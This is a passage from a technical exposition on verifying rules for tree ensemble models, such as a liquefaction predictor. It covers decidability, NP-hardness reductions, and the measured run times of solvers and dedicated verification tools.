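The rules so far concern one, two or three inputs at a time, and a solver can answer all the resulting queries if it has enough time. A class of yes/no questions is decidable if a single algorithm answers every question in the class correctly after finitely many steps. Some queries about tree ensembles fall outside every decidable class, and even a decidable query can take too long to answer in practice.

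### Why linear rules always have an answer

For any choice of one leaf from each tree, the conditions on the paths to those leaves are linear inequalities, and the leaf weights add up to a known score. If the negated rule also consists of linear inequalities, finding an input that satisfies them all is a linear programming problem, which simplex solves exactly. An ensemble has finitely many combinations of leaves, so an algorithm can try each one and return sat if any has a solution and unsat otherwise. For rule B, it picks two leaves from each tree, one for each copy of the model.

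A solver skips most of this enumeration, but Kumar can count on an answer because the full enumeration would always produce one. His four rules all fall in QF_LRA, linear real arithmetic without quantifiers, and so do many rules he did not need. Both rules and splits may compare weighted sums of features, although the cells are no longer boxes if the splits do.

The model's parameters can also be uncertain. An engineer might want to know whether the model could break rule A if every leaf weight were off by up to 0.01. The weights become variables, but the trees only add them, so the query stays linear. This is not true of neural networks, which multiply their weights by values that depend on the input. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) proves that uncertain weights make verifying a neural network as hard as solving general systems of polynomial equations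 and inequalities, even if every node just passes on its weighted sum, and even if each weight can vary only within a very narrow range.

Some rules combine "for all" with "there exists", such as "for every site with shallow groundwater beside a river, there exists a PGA in the domain at which the model predicts spreading". This rule fails if some site has a score of at most zero at every PGA, so the query still contains a quantifier. In a tree ensemble, the score is constant between neighbouring PGA thresholds, so the quantifier can be replaced with one copy of the model per segment. If the model satisfies rule B, a single copy at 0.57 g is enough.

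### What takes a query out of linear arithmetic

The trees add only a finite choice of leaves to the problem. Any further difficulty comes from the rule or from input features calculated from other features.

| What the query contains | Example | Decidable? |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sums compared with constants | rules A to D | yes |
| A monotone function of one feature | $\ln \ell < -0.5$ | yes, after moving the threshold |
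| Sums of products | $10s\ell - g < 2$ | yes |
| Exponentials mixed with sums and products | $g\,e^{-\ell} + s < 3$ | unknown in general |
| Sine of an unbounded variable, with products | $\sin x = 0$ and $xy > 1$ | not in general |
| Products of unbounded whole numbers | $x^3 + y^3 = z^3 + 5$ | not in general |

A condition on a monotone function of one feature needs no new arithmetic, because it can be converted to a threshold on the feature itself. For example, $\ln \ell < -0.5$ becomes $\ell < e^{-0.5} \approx 0.607$. The new threshold is irrational, so the encoder cannot write it out in full, but it only has to place the threshold in the right order among the others on distance. Computing enough digits always determines that order, since $e^\theta$ is irrational for every nonzero rational $\theta$.

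The function does not have to be monotone if the feature has bounds. Suppose a model encodes the season as $\sin(2\pi d/365)$, where $d$ is the day of the year. The sine exceeds 0.5 between about day 30 and day 152, so a split at 0.5 becomes two ordinary comparisons of $d$ with constants.

A split on a ratio, such as the height $H$ of a free face divided by its distance $L$, can also stay linear, like the temperature splits in the solubility model. For a product of positive features, the encoder can use logarithms as variables, because $HL<\theta$ is equivalent to $\ln H+\ln L<\ln\theta$. Splits on $H$ or $L$ alone convert in the same way. The rule based on Zhang and colleagues' displacement formula also becomes linear in $\ln L$ and $\ln H$ if the model predicts the logarithm of displacement and the formula's other factors are constant.

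Logarithms no longer help when a sum contains both products and single features. With slope in per cent and distance in kilometres, $10s\ell$ is roughly the height in metres of a site above the river bank, if the slope is even. Subtracting the groundwater depth gives the height of the water table above the bank. For a site 0.5 km away on a 1% slope with groundwater at 2 m, this is 5 − 2 = 3 m. An engineer might well add this height to a model as a feature, and splits on it are polynomial inequalities.

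Tarski proved that the arithmetic of real numbers with addition and multiplication is decidable. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Decidability over the Reals*, stress that the general procedure, which removes quantifiers one after another, takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. Such time can grow like $2^{2^n}$, which is 65,536 for $n=4$ and has 309 digits for $n=10$. They add that the lower bound applies even to purely linear formulas, so products alone do not cause it. Searching for a counterexample is easier because all the variables are under "there exists". Canny showed in 1988 that such queries need only polynomial memory, although the methods in common use can still take time doubly exponential in the number of variables.

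One can also keep the query linear by replacing the product $10s\ell$ with a new variable that can range from 0 to 345 m, as the product does over Kumar's domain. The query then covers every real site and many impossible ones. An unsat answer therefore still proves the rule, but a counterexample may have a height that does not match its slope and distance. Running the model on the returned slope, distance and groundwater depth shows whether the counterexample is real.

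Nobody knows whether a general decision procedure exists for real arithmetic with the exponential function. Macintyre and Wilkie proved in 1996 that one does if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement in number theory, is true. The difficulty is deciding whether two expressions are exactly equal. Computing enough digits will show any difference between them, but no number of matching digits proves that they are equal. The conjecture would rule out unexpected equalities involving exponentials.

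The sine function makes the problem undecidable if its argument is unbounded. The equation $\sin x=0$ holds exactly at the whole-number multiples of $\pi$, so a formula can use it to force other variables to be whole numbers. The formula can then express any polynomial equation in whole numbers, and in 1970 Matiyasevich completed the proof that no algorithm can decide whether such equations have solutions. Richardson had proved an early undecidability result of this type in 1968 using the exponential function, which later work showed to be unnecessary.

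Nonlinear arithmetic over unbounded whole numbers is undecidable, by Matiyasevich's theorem. This rarely matters for a trained model. The input domain limits a whole-number feature, such as the number of storeys in a building, to finitely many values, so an algorithm can try each one.

### Answers with a chosen numerical error

Most of these obstacles disappear if the user accepts a small numerical error, as Gao, Avigad and Clarke show in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals* (2012). The user picks a tolerance $\delta>0$, and the solver returns one of two answers:

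- *unsat*: the formula has no solution.
- *δ-sat*: the formula has a solution after a weakening that relaxes every equation and inequality by $\delta$.

With $\delta=0.001$, for example, the weakened form of $x=0$ is $|x|\le 0.001$. Every solution of the original formula also solves the weakened one, so an unsat answer means that the original has no solution, which proves the rule. If the answer is δ-sat, either the rule fails, or it holds but would fail after a change of at most $\delta$ in the formula's terms. If a formula has no solution but its weakened form does, the solver may return either unsat or δ-sat.

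Gao and colleagues prove that this relaxed problem is decidable whenever each variable has a bounded range and a computer can calculate each function to any desired accuracy. Exponentials, sines and the solutions of many differential equations all qualify. The proof uses a grid:

1. Computable functions on a bounded domain are continuous, and one can calculate how close two points must be for every function in the formula to differ by less than $\delta/4$ between them.
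2. Lay a grid at least that fine over the domain.
3. Evaluate every function at every grid point with an error below $\delta/8$.

If the formula had a solution, some nearby grid point would come close to satisfying it, so if no grid point does, the answer is unsat. Kumar's test grid could not give this guarantee because a tree ensemble's score jumps at thresholds.

Trees fit into the method because their jumps come from the "and" and "or" in the formula, while each comparison is continuous. But the weakening also relaxes the comparisons in the splits. In the toy ensemble, a site 1.0005 km from a free face gets −0.3 from the smaller tree. With a tolerance of 0.001, the solver may treat the site as nearer than 1 km and use 0.2 instead. The score would then be wrong by 0.5, far more than the tolerance. Anyone who gets a δ-sat answer should therefore run the model on the returned input before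 calling it a counterexample.

A rule that holds with no margin may never get a proof this way. Some sites that meet the premise of rule C have a toy score of exactly zero, which the rule allows. These sites satisfy the weakened query for every positive $\delta$, so the solver can return δ-sat however small the tolerance.

For formulas with exponentials and sines, the relaxed problem is NP-complete, as hard as the linear queries. With differential equations it is PSPACE-complete, which most researchers believe to be harder. The solver dReal, by Gao, Kong and Clarke, implements the approach. It tracks an interval of possible values for each variable, uses the constraints to shrink the intervals, and splits them when they stop shrinking.

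### Models in a feedback loop

A prediction can influence the next input. Suppose a tree ensemble decides each day how much groundwater to pump from beneath a river bank. The next day's groundwater depth depends on the pumping and the rain, and the ensemble uses that depth for its next decision. An engineer may want to prove that the groundwater never rises to within 1 m of the surface.

If the depth changes linearly and the rule covers 30 days, the query contains 30 copies of the ensemble connected by linear equations, which makes it large but keeps it in QF_LRA. If a differential equation describes the flow of groundwater between decisions, a solver with a tolerance can check the same 30 days. Gao and colleagues explain that an unsat answer then proves the system is safe for that number of steps, while δ-sat means that a small disturbance could make it unsafe. They argue that such a system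 can hardly count as safe in practice.

Without a limit on the number of steps, it is undecidable in general whether the loop ever reaches a given state, even when each step only adds constants. Minsky showed that a program can carry out any computation with two counters that start at zero and can grow without bound, using only instructions that add 1 to a counter, subtract 1, or branch when a counter is zero. A set of trees can encode such a program, because each instruction only compares the current line number and the counters with constants. An algorithm that could always answer the reachability question would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

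An engineer can sometimes avoid the unlimited search by finding a safe region that the system never leaves. If one query proves that groundwater between 1.5 m and 4 m today will always be in that range tomorrow, then groundwater that starts in the range stays there for all time. The hard part is guessing a suitable region.

### Why linear queries can still be hard

Complexity theory measures how the computation needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. The class NP contains the yes/no questions for which every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. An NP-complete question is at least as hard as every other question in the class. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete question, and most researchers believe none exists.

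Deciding whether a counterexample exists is in NP, because one run of the model can check a proposed counterexample. For linear queries in general, Wurm cites a 1985 theorem by Sontag that places the search for a solution at the level of NP. Proving a rule means showing that no counterexample exists, so it is in coNP, and it is coNP-complete whenever finding a counterexample is NP-complete.

A counterexample to one of Kumar's rules is four or five numbers. But if NP and coNP are different classes, as most researchers believe, then in any certificate format, the proofs of some true rules must grow faster than any power of the number of leaves in the ensemble.

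The hardness result for tree ensembles comes from Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, which studies how an attacker could change an input, such as a spam message, to escape detection. The proof encodes 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem, as a tree ensemble. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of yes/no variables makes every clause in a list true, where each clause joins three variables or their negations with "or".

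Each variable in a 3-SAT problem becomes a feature, which counts as true when its value is above 0.5, and each clause becomes a tree of depth 3. For a problem with 13 clauses, each tree outputs −13 if all three alternatives in its clause are false and 1 otherwise. An assignment that makes every clause true scores 13. If any clause is false, the other twelve trees add at most 12, so the score is at most −1. An input with a positive score therefore exists exactly when the 3-SAT problem has a solution. Anyone who could always find violations of rules like rule A in polynomial time could also solve 3-SAT in polynomial time.

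A small change to the construction shows that rule B is just as hard to decide. Each tree gets a new root that splits on PGA. The branch for weaker shaking leads to the original clause tree, and the branch for stronger shaking leads to a leaf of weight zero. When PGA rises past the threshold, the score goes from its old value to zero. The score falls only if the old value was positive, so the model breaks rule B exactly when the clauses have a solution.

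Sensitivity, where a change in chosen features flips the label, needs a separate hardness proof if only one feature may change. Ahmad and colleagues also start from 3-SAT, but add a clause that contains only a new variable. While that variable is false, its clause is false and the score is negative. Making it true can raise the score above zero only if all the original clauses are true. The label is therefore sensitive to the new variable exactly when the original problem has a solution.

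#### Subset sum with trees of depth 1

The proof by Ahmad and colleagues needs trees of depth 3 and leaves open whether shallower trees are easier. Varshney, Gupta and colleagues (2026) settle this in *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles* using a different NP-complete problem, subset sum, which asks whether some of the integers in a list add up to a target.

Take the integers 3, 5 and 8 and the target 11. Each integer gets a yes/no feature and a tree with one split, which outputs the integer if the feature is on and 0 if it is off. One more feature, $y$, has a tree that outputs −11.5 when $y$ is off and −10.5 when it is on. The ensemble then gives these scores:

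| Integers switched on | Sum | Score with $y$ off | Score with $y$ on |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | −11.5 | −10.5 |
| 3 | 3 | −8.5 | −7.5 |
| 5 | 5 | −6.5 | −5.5 |
| 8 | 8 | −3.5 | −2.5 |
| 3 and 5 | 8 | −3.5 | −2.5 |
| 3 and 8 | 11 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 and 8 | 13 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 3, 5 and 8 | 16 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

Changing $y$ flips the label only when the chosen integers add up to 11. If the target were 12, the last tree would output −12.5 or −11.5, and no row would change sign, because no subset adds up to 12. A method that checks sensitivity to $y$ therefore also solves subset sum.

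The prediction here flips between probabilities of 38% and 62%, which does not meet the confidence gap of 0.15 that Ahmad and colleagues use. Doubling all the leaf weights changes the two scores to −1 and 1, which correspond to probabilities of 27% and 73%. These meet the gap, so the problem is still hard when the gap is required.

Rules A and B are quick to check at depth 1 because the features don't interact. The highest score under rule A's premise is the sum of each feature's highest contribution, and rule B depends only on the step function for PGA. Sensitivity is harder because it depends on whether the other features can bring the score close enough to zero for one more change to flip its sign.

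Rules with a score limit are also hard when trees have depth 2 or more. MAX-2-SAT, another NP-complete problem, is the problem of deciding whether some assignment makes at least $k$ clauses true when each clause has two alternatives. For each clause, a tree of depth 2 can output 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false. With a base score of $\tfrac12-k$, the total is positive exactly when at least $k$ clauses are true. Each tree uses only two features, so the argument also covers explainable boosting machines with pairwise interactions.

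The subset-sum reduction depends on integers with many digits. With small integers, a program can build up the list of reachable sums instead of trying every subset. The eight subsets above have seven different sums, and positive integers that total 1,000 have at most 1,001 different subset sums. The same method checks sensitivity quickly for a depth-1 ensemble whose leaf weights have few digits. The 3-SAT and MAX-2-SAT reductions use only small whole numbers or simple fractions, so limiting the precision of the weights does not remove the difficulty for deeper trees.

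### Cases that stay easy

NP-completeness describes the worst case, and the trees in these reductions are very different from trained ones. Kantchelian and colleagues point out that ensembles produced by ordinary training may be easy to handle in practice. For some kinds of ensemble, the problem can provably be solved in polynomial time.

A single tree is easy to check. For rule A, a program visits each leaf and tests whether its box includes groundwater depths greater than 5 m and whether its weight is positive. For rule B or sensitivity, the program compares pairs of leaves.

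The problem is also easy when there are only a few trees. If $T$ trees have at most $L$ leaves each, there are at most $L^T$ ways to choose one leaf from each tree. For three trees with 32 leaves, that is 32,768. With $T$ fixed, $L^T$ is a polynomial in the number of leaves, however deep the trees are. The number of leaves can grow exponentially with depth, but then the file that describes the model is exponentially long too. Ahmad and colleagues correctly state that the problem is easy if both the number of trees and their depth are fixed. They also state that it remains NP-hard if only the number of trees is fixed, which cannot be true in the usual sense unless every problem in NP is easy.

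For the Christchurch models, the most relevant case is a fixed number of features. All the reductions above add a feature for every variable or integer, while Kumar's models have four features regardless of how many trees they contain. If an ensemble has $K$ splits over $n$ features, the number of boxes in its grid is at most

$$\Big(\frac{K}{n}+1\Big)^{n}.$$

For 2,280 splits and four features, this gives $571^4$, or about 10¹¹, as stated earlier. Doubling the splits multiplies the limit by about 16, which is steep but polynomial growth. With 28 features, as in one of Ahmad and colleagues' benchmarks, ten thresholds per feature allow more than 10²⁹ boxes.

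With four features, it is feasible to check every box. Kumar's program evaluated its 1.6 billion grid points in 184 s. At that speed, evaluating one point in every box would take about three and a half hours. If the boxes are also split at the rule's thresholds, this decides rules A, C and D exactly, which an evenly spaced grid can't do.

Varshney and colleagues add that sensitivity is easy to decide for depth-1 trees if few features stay fixed, even if many may change. If the changing features together contribute between a minimum $m$ and a maximum $M$, the label can flip when the fixed features contribute a sum between $-M$ and $-m$. Each fixed feature has only a limited number of possible contributions, so with three fixed features a program can try every combination.

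### Ensembles trained for fast checks

Training can also produce models that are easy to check by design. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*, by Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, does this for local robustness, the property that an attacker cannot flip the label of a given input by making a limited change to it. In an ordinary ensemble, one tree may give the attacker the best result if groundwater is slightly deeper, and another if it is slightly shallower. The problem is hard because the attacker cannot have both, so checking robustness requires finding the attacker's best compromise across hundreds of trees.

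A large-spread ensemble removes the conflict. If the attacker can change each feature by at most $k$, any two thresholds on the same feature in different trees must be more than $2k$ apart. A value can then lie within $k$ of the thresholds of only one tree, so for each feature the attacker can affect only one tree. The check becomes a short calculation:

1. In each tree, find the leaves that the attacker can reach.
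2. Among these, take the leaf that moves the score furthest towards the wrong label.
3. Add up the moves and see whether the score crosses zero.

The toy ensemble qualifies for every $k$ because its two trees share no feature. A site with groundwater at 2.7 m, a PGA of 0.40 g and a free face at 1.1 km scores −0.1 − 0.3 = −0.4. If each number can change by up to 0.05, only the PGA threshold is within reach. The score rises by at most 0.15, to −0.25, so the prediction is robust. If each can change by up to 0.15, the attacker can also bring the free face nearer than 1 km, which adds another 0.5. The score then reaches 0.25 and the label flips.

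This check takes time linear in the number of nodes, but only for attackers with a separate limit on each feature, known as $L_\infty$ attackers. Other attackers have a shared budget, such as a limit on the number of features they change ($L_0$) or on the total size of the changes ($L_1$). Choosing which trees to attack within that budget resembles the knapsack problem. Calzavara and colleagues prove that verifying robustness against such attackers remains NP-hard even for large-spread ensembles. They also give an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the budget's numerical value, which makes it practical when the budget is a small whole number. For $L_0$ attackers, who can change a feature by any amount, no gap between thresholds is wide enough, so the definition in effect forbids two trees from sharing a feature.

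The training algorithm is a modified version of LightGBM, a gradient-boosting library similar to XGBoost. Once a tree uses a threshold on a feature, later trees cannot use a different threshold too close to it on the same feature. In tests on two image datasets and one of spam web pages, this restriction did not reduce accuracy (to two decimals) for $L_\infty$ attackers and reduced it by at most three percentage points for the others.

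Those datasets have between 254 and 784 features, which leaves plenty of room for thresholds. The Christchurch data would leave much less, because PGA spans only 0.24 g. At most 24 trees could split on PGA if the model is to withstand errors of 0.005 g, and Kumar's main model has 100 trees. The fast check also covers only the neighbourhood of one input at a time, but Rules A to D apply across wide regions of the domain, where a feature can cross the thresholds of many trees at once.

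## Measured run times and methods built for trees

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so only measurements can show how long a query about a real model takes. Published times range from a fraction of a second to more than an hour, sometimes for models of the same size. General SMT solvers accept the widest range of rules, but methods built for trees are faster on some queries. Several of these methods also give a useful answer if the user stops them early.

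### Run times with a general solver

Z3 answered each of Kumar's single-input queries on the unconstrained XGBoost model within a second, taking 0.19 s for rule C and 0.7 s for rule D, and every answer was sat. The monotone-constrained XGBoost model also breaks rules A, C and D, so Kumar's XGBoost results contain no proof of a single-input rule. His only timed proofs are of rule B, where the two-copy query took 480 s. The sub-second times are a poor guide to how long a proof would take, because a solver can stop at the first counterexample but must exclude every combination of leaves to prove a rule.

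The slowest query, rule C on the unconstrained EBM, took 1,331 s even though its answer was also sat. The query needed Z3's specialised solver for QF_LRA. Rule C took about 7,000 times as long on the EBM as on XGBoost, although the EBM's encoding is only about 11 times as large. Size alone could explain this difference only if run time grew faster than the cube of the encoding's size.

Rule B takes long to check partly because its query has a fifth variable, the second PGA value. This variable raises the limit from about 10¹¹ boxes to about 6 × 10¹³, a factor of 571.

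Ahmad and colleagues compared plain SMT with their pseudo-Boolean encoding on sensitivity queries, which also contain two copies of the model. They let one feature change at a time, required a gap of 0.15 and stopped each query after an hour. The times below are averages over the features they tested. "Robust" marks models trained to resist small changes to the input.

| Model | Trees | Depth | Features | Plain SMT | Pseudo-Boolean |
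|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, robust | 4 | 5 | 11 | 2.8 s | 2.8 s |
| Diabetes, robust | 20 | 5 | 9 | 3.4 s | 3.0 s |
| Diabetes, ordinary | 20 | 5 | 9 | 57 s | 5.8 s |
| Cod-rna, ordinary | 80 | 4 | 8 | 106 s | 8.3 s |
| Handwritten digits, robust | 50 | 6 | 784 | over 1 h | 15 s |
| IJCNN, robust | 60 | 8 | 23 | over 1 h | 331 s |
| Higgs (particle physics), ordinary | 100 | 8 | 28 | over 1 h | 1,188 s |
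| Synthetic | 100 | 6 | 10 | over 1 h | 5.6 s |
| Synthetic | 200 | 6 | 10 | over 1 h | 16 s |

Both columns report run times for Z3, so the difference comes from the encoding. A dedicated pseudo-Boolean solver performed about as well as Z3 on the same constraints. The SMT times are somewhat less certain because Ahmad and colleagues wrote that implementation themselves, following a published encoding. Some pseudo-Boolean queries for the Higgs and IJCNN models also exceeded the one-hour limit, so those two averages understate the full run time.

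### What makes a query slow

On the synthetic models, the choice of feature affected run time more than the number of trees did. The average pseudo-Boolean time was 5.6 s for 100 trees, 7.4 s for 150, 6.4 s for 175 and 16 s for 200. With 200 trees, single queries took from 4.4 s to 125 s, depending on the feature.

Depth has a stronger effect on the size of the formula, because each extra level can double the number of leaves. The 80 cod-rna trees of depth 4 have at most 1,280 leaves, and the 100 Higgs trees of depth 8 have up to 25,600. The Higgs queries took about 140 times as long. But the Higgs model also has 28 features instead of 8, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the slowdown is due to depth.

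The digit model needed only 15 s per query, although it has 784 features, one per pixel, and more features allow more combinations of thresholds. Ahmad and colleagues tested ten of the pixels and found the model sensitive to none of them, so each of these fast answers was a proof of insensitivity. A single pixel probably appears in few splits, so the two copies of the model would agree almost everywhere, leaving the solver little to search.

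The two diabetes models have the same number of trees, depth and features, but plain SMT took 17 times as long on the ordinary one. Something other than size must affect the run time, and one likely factor is how close the model comes to breaking the rule. The solver finds conflicts late when the highest score is just below the limit, and counterexamples are rare when it is just above.

An experiment with the robust IJCNN model fits this explanation. Ahmad and colleagues changed only the required gap between the two predicted probabilities:

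| Gap $\pi$ | Scores required | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | above 0.41 and below −0.41 | 15.8 s |
| 0.15 | above 0.62 and below −0.62 | 16.0 s |
| 0.20 | above 0.85 and below −0.85 | 17.0 s |
| 0.40 | above 2.20 and below −2.20 | 1,100 s |
| 0.45 | above 2.94 and below −2.94 | 923 s |

A larger gap leaves fewer qualifying pairs, so the solver has to rule out more candidates before it finds a qualifying pair or proves that none exists. However, these times come from one model and were published without the solver's answers.

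The precision factor $\alpha$, by contrast, had little effect on run time. Ahmad and colleagues raised it from 100 to 1,000,000, and the time stayed between 15.7 s and 22.4 s. An engineer can therefore choose a high precision and avoid most false counterexamples without adding much run time.

### A pair of trees that defeats simple bounds

The dedicated methods replace the question "can the score be above zero?" with "how high can the score get?" The simplest upper limit adds up the highest leaf weight of every tree. It is always valid, but usually too high, because no single input reaches all those leaves. Two small trees show the problem. Both test whether the free face is nearer than 1 km and whether PGA is at least 0.42 g, and the base score is −1.5:

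| Site | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near, strong shaking | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Near, weak shaking | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Far, strong shaking | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Far, weak shaking | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |

The model never predicts spreading, but the simple limit cannot prove this because the highest leaves add up to 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5. Each method below lowers the limit to −0.5 in a different way.

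### Mixed-integer programming

Kantchelian and colleagues introduced the use of mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) for tree ensembles in 2015. Their encoding, as Varshney and colleagues restate it, has a 0/1 variable for each threshold and a variable between 0 and 1 for each leaf. The leaf variables of a tree add up to 1. At each split, the leaves on the yes-side can have a total of at most $p$, the variable for that threshold, and the leaves on the no-side at most $1-p$. A MILP solver then maximises the score:

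1. It lets the 0/1 variables take fractional values. The problem becomes an ordinary linear program, whose maximum is an upper bound on the true score.
2. If the bound is at most zero, the rule holds. If the best solution uses only whole numbers and scores above zero, it is a counterexample.
3. Otherwise the solver picks a fractional variable, creates one subproblem where it is 0 and another where it is 1, and repeats the process on both.

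For the pair of trees, the linear program sets both threshold variables to ½. It can then put half of each tree's weight on each of that tree's two leaves worth 1, so the bound is again 0.5. Suppose the solver splits on distance. If the free face is near, tree 1 contributes at most $1-v$ and tree 2 at most $v$, where $v$ is the variable for strong shaking, so the total is at most 1 and the score at most −0.5. The far case gives the same result, so a single split proves the rule.

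If the user stops the search early, the highest bound among the unfinished subproblems is still a valid upper bound on the score. An SMT solver that times out gives no comparable bound. However, commercial MILP solvers calculate in floating-point numbers and tolerate tiny violations of the constraints, so "infeasible" is not an exact proof like an SMT solver's "unsat". A margin in the rule, like the one that covers XGBoost's rounding, reduces the risk of a wrong result.

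MILP was slow on large ensembles for years. Varshney and colleagues revived it in 2026 with SViM, a tool that checks sensitivity using the commercial solver Gurobi. Much of SViM's speed comes from how it handles leaves whose path never tests the feature that changes. Suppose PGA changes, and a tree sends every site beyond 1 km straight to a leaf with weight −0.3. Such a site reaches that leaf whatever its PGA, so SViM adds the constraint that the leaf's variable has the same value in both copies of the model.

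It also subtracts the two score conditions from each other. One input must score at least $\delta$ and the other at most $-\delta$, so the difference must be at least $2\delta$. The unaffected leaves cancel in the difference, which leaves a much shorter inequality:

$$\sum_{n\ \text{affected}} w_n\big(t_n^{(1)}-t_n^{(2)}\big)\ \ge\ 2\delta.$$

Here $w_n$ is the weight of leaf $n$, and $t_n^{(1)}$ and $t_n^{(2)}$ are its variables in the two copies. Varshney and colleagues prove that neither addition changes the set of solutions. When they removed the additions one at a time, they found that the short inequality had most of the effect. With it in place, the equal-leaf constraints made little further difference. SViM also has Gurobi maximise the difference between the two scores, because this steers the search towards pairs whose difference exceeds the gap, though any such pair would be enough.

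The tests covered 1,290 sensitivity queries on models with two classes, with a limit of one hour on a single processor core:

| Method | Queries that timed out | Average speed-up of SViM |
|---|---|---|
| SViM | 0 | – |
| Pseudo-Boolean encoding | 205 | about 5 times |
| Original MILP encoding | 153 | about 8 times |

Varshney and colleagues describe the original MILP encoding as slower than the pseudo-Boolean one. That matches the average speed-ups, but the MILP encoding timed out less often, so neither is better on every query. SViM again finished every query in a set of 538 about models with several classes, and was about 15 times as fast as the original encoding, which timed out on 256.

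These are the newest figures for large ensembles, but the headline claim of "800 trees of depth 8" combines figures from different models. The models with 800 trees have an average depth of 4 or 5, and those with an average depth of 8 have 60 trees. The speed-ups apply only to rules that compare two inputs. A query for rule A, C or D contains one copy of the model, so it has no pairs of equal leaves to cancel. Rule B could benefit, because pairs of equal leaves whose paths never test PGA cancel in its query.

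### Merging compatible leaves

Another approach treats the ensemble as a graph. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) makes each leaf a node and connects two leaves from different trees if their boxes overlap. A clique is a group of nodes that are all connected to each other. If every pair of boxes in a group overlaps, all the boxes share a common region. A clique with one leaf from each tree therefore corresponds to a set of inputs that reach exactly those leaves.

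The method merges trees step by step. For the pair above, each leaf of tree 1 overlaps only the tree 2 leaf for the same kind of site. Merging the trees gives four combined leaves, each with the value 0 + 1 = 1, and the upper limit falls from 0.5 to −0.5.

With more trees, the method first merges them in small groups, adds up the highest combined leaf value from each group, and then merges the groups. Every round gives a valid upper bound, so the method can prove a rule even if it stops early. To refute a rule, it needs a concrete input, which it produces only after merging all the trees.

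The amount of computation depends on how many combined leaves survive. For $m$ leaves and $d$ features, Chen and colleagues bound the number of complete combinations by the order of $(2m)^d$, so full merging is practical if there are few features or few trees. With pairwise merging, 100 trees need seven rounds, and each round can be exponentially harder than the one before. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2021) reports that the method usually stalls after two or three rounds.

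In 2019, Chen and colleagues obtained better approximations than competing methods in every reported case and were faster in 15 of 18. They tested robustness around single inputs, where most leaves are out of reach and the graph is small. Rule A restricts only groundwater depth and leaves the other three features free, so its graph would be much larger.

### Best-first search

Veritas, the tool from Devos, Meert and Davis's 2021 paper, uses the same notion of compatible leaves but chooses them one tree at a time. It keeps a list of partial choices. The potential of a partial choice is the sum of the leaf weights chosen so far and the highest compatible leaf weight in each remaining tree. Veritas always extends the partial choice with the highest potential, a strategy known as A* search.

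For the pair of trees, the empty choice has a potential of 0.5. Once Veritas chooses a leaf of tree 1, only one leaf of tree 2 is compatible with it. If the chosen leaf is worth 1, the compatible leaf is worth 0, and vice versa. All four choices therefore have a potential of −0.5, which proves the rule before Veritas picks any leaf of tree 2.

The highest potential on the list is a valid upper bound at every moment, because the potential never underestimates what a partial choice can still reach. For a lower bound, Veritas reduces the importance of the remaining trees in the ranking, so that nearly complete choices come first. Each complete choice corresponds to a real input, and its score is a lower bound on the maximum. An interrupted run can therefore end in three ways:

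- The upper bound is at most zero, so the rule holds.
- The lower bound is above zero, so the rule fails and the input is a counterexample.
- Zero lies between the bounds, so the rule remains undecided.

Veritas can also maximise the difference between two scores, so it can be used to check rule B. The largest fall in the score as PGA rises is at least zero, because two equal inputs give a fall of zero. Veritas therefore proves the rule only if its upper bound on the fall reaches zero. An upper bound of 0.05 would still prove that stronger shaking never lowers the score by more than 0.05, which may be enough for some engineers.

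Veritas can easily include limits on single features, because it can delete the leaves those limits exclude before it starts. For rules that relate features to each other, the user has to supply a test of whether a box still contains an allowed input, and that test can itself be a satisfiability problem. An SMT solver accepts any linear relation directly.

The preprint *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (2020) compares Veritas with the clique method on 2,160 random queries for each of four datasets, using models with 25 to 500 trees of depth 3 to 8. Veritas always found a better upper bound, and it found the exact maximum three to five times as often. The gap between its upper and lower bounds was at most half the upper bound in more than 95% of queries on three datasets and in 69% on the fourth, the Higgs data. The clique method achieved a gap that small in only 3% to 11% of queries.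 Bounds with a wide gap can still settle a rule if zero does not lie between them.

Ahmad and colleagues later found Veritas slow on their sensitivity queries. It averaged 346 s on the cod-rna model, where the pseudo-Boolean method took 8.3 s. It found no solution within an hour on the digit and Higgs models, and ran out of memory on an IJCNN model after about 900 s. The comparison is not quite even, because Veritas searched for the largest possible difference, while the pseudo-Boolean method searched for any pair whose difference exceeded the gap. When Ahmad and colleagues gave both tools the same time, Veritas did at least as well for 45% to 82% of the features on the breast-cancer and diabetes models, but for none on cod-rna.

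### Following boxes through the trees

Two other tools follow whole boxes of inputs through the ensemble. The first, Ranzato and Zanella's silva (2020), uses abstract interpretation, a program analysis technique that replaces exact sets of values with simpler sets that contain them, in this case boxes. *Fair Training of Decision Tree Classifiers* (2021) describes how silva stacks the trees into one large tree by replacing each leaf of one tree with a copy of the next.

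For the pair of trees, the stacked tree has 4 × 4 = 16 leaves. A box that reaches the leaf for near sites with weak shaking can reach only the matching leaf in the copy of tree 2. So only four of the 16 leaves are reachable, and all have a score of −0.5. In a large ensemble the stacked tree would be far too big to build, so silva uses several optimisations to limit its size.

Silva checks stability, meaning that every input in a region gets the same label, and stops at the first counterexample. According to *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021), its answers are exact for trees whose splits test one feature at a time. It handled up to 150 trees of depth 10 on handwritten digits.

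*Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) reports that silva could not decide 168 inputs even with 100 GB of memory, so the model's robustness was known only to within ±0.02. In another test, silva took 14,448 s on the digit test set, while the check for specially trained large-spread ensembles took 129 s.

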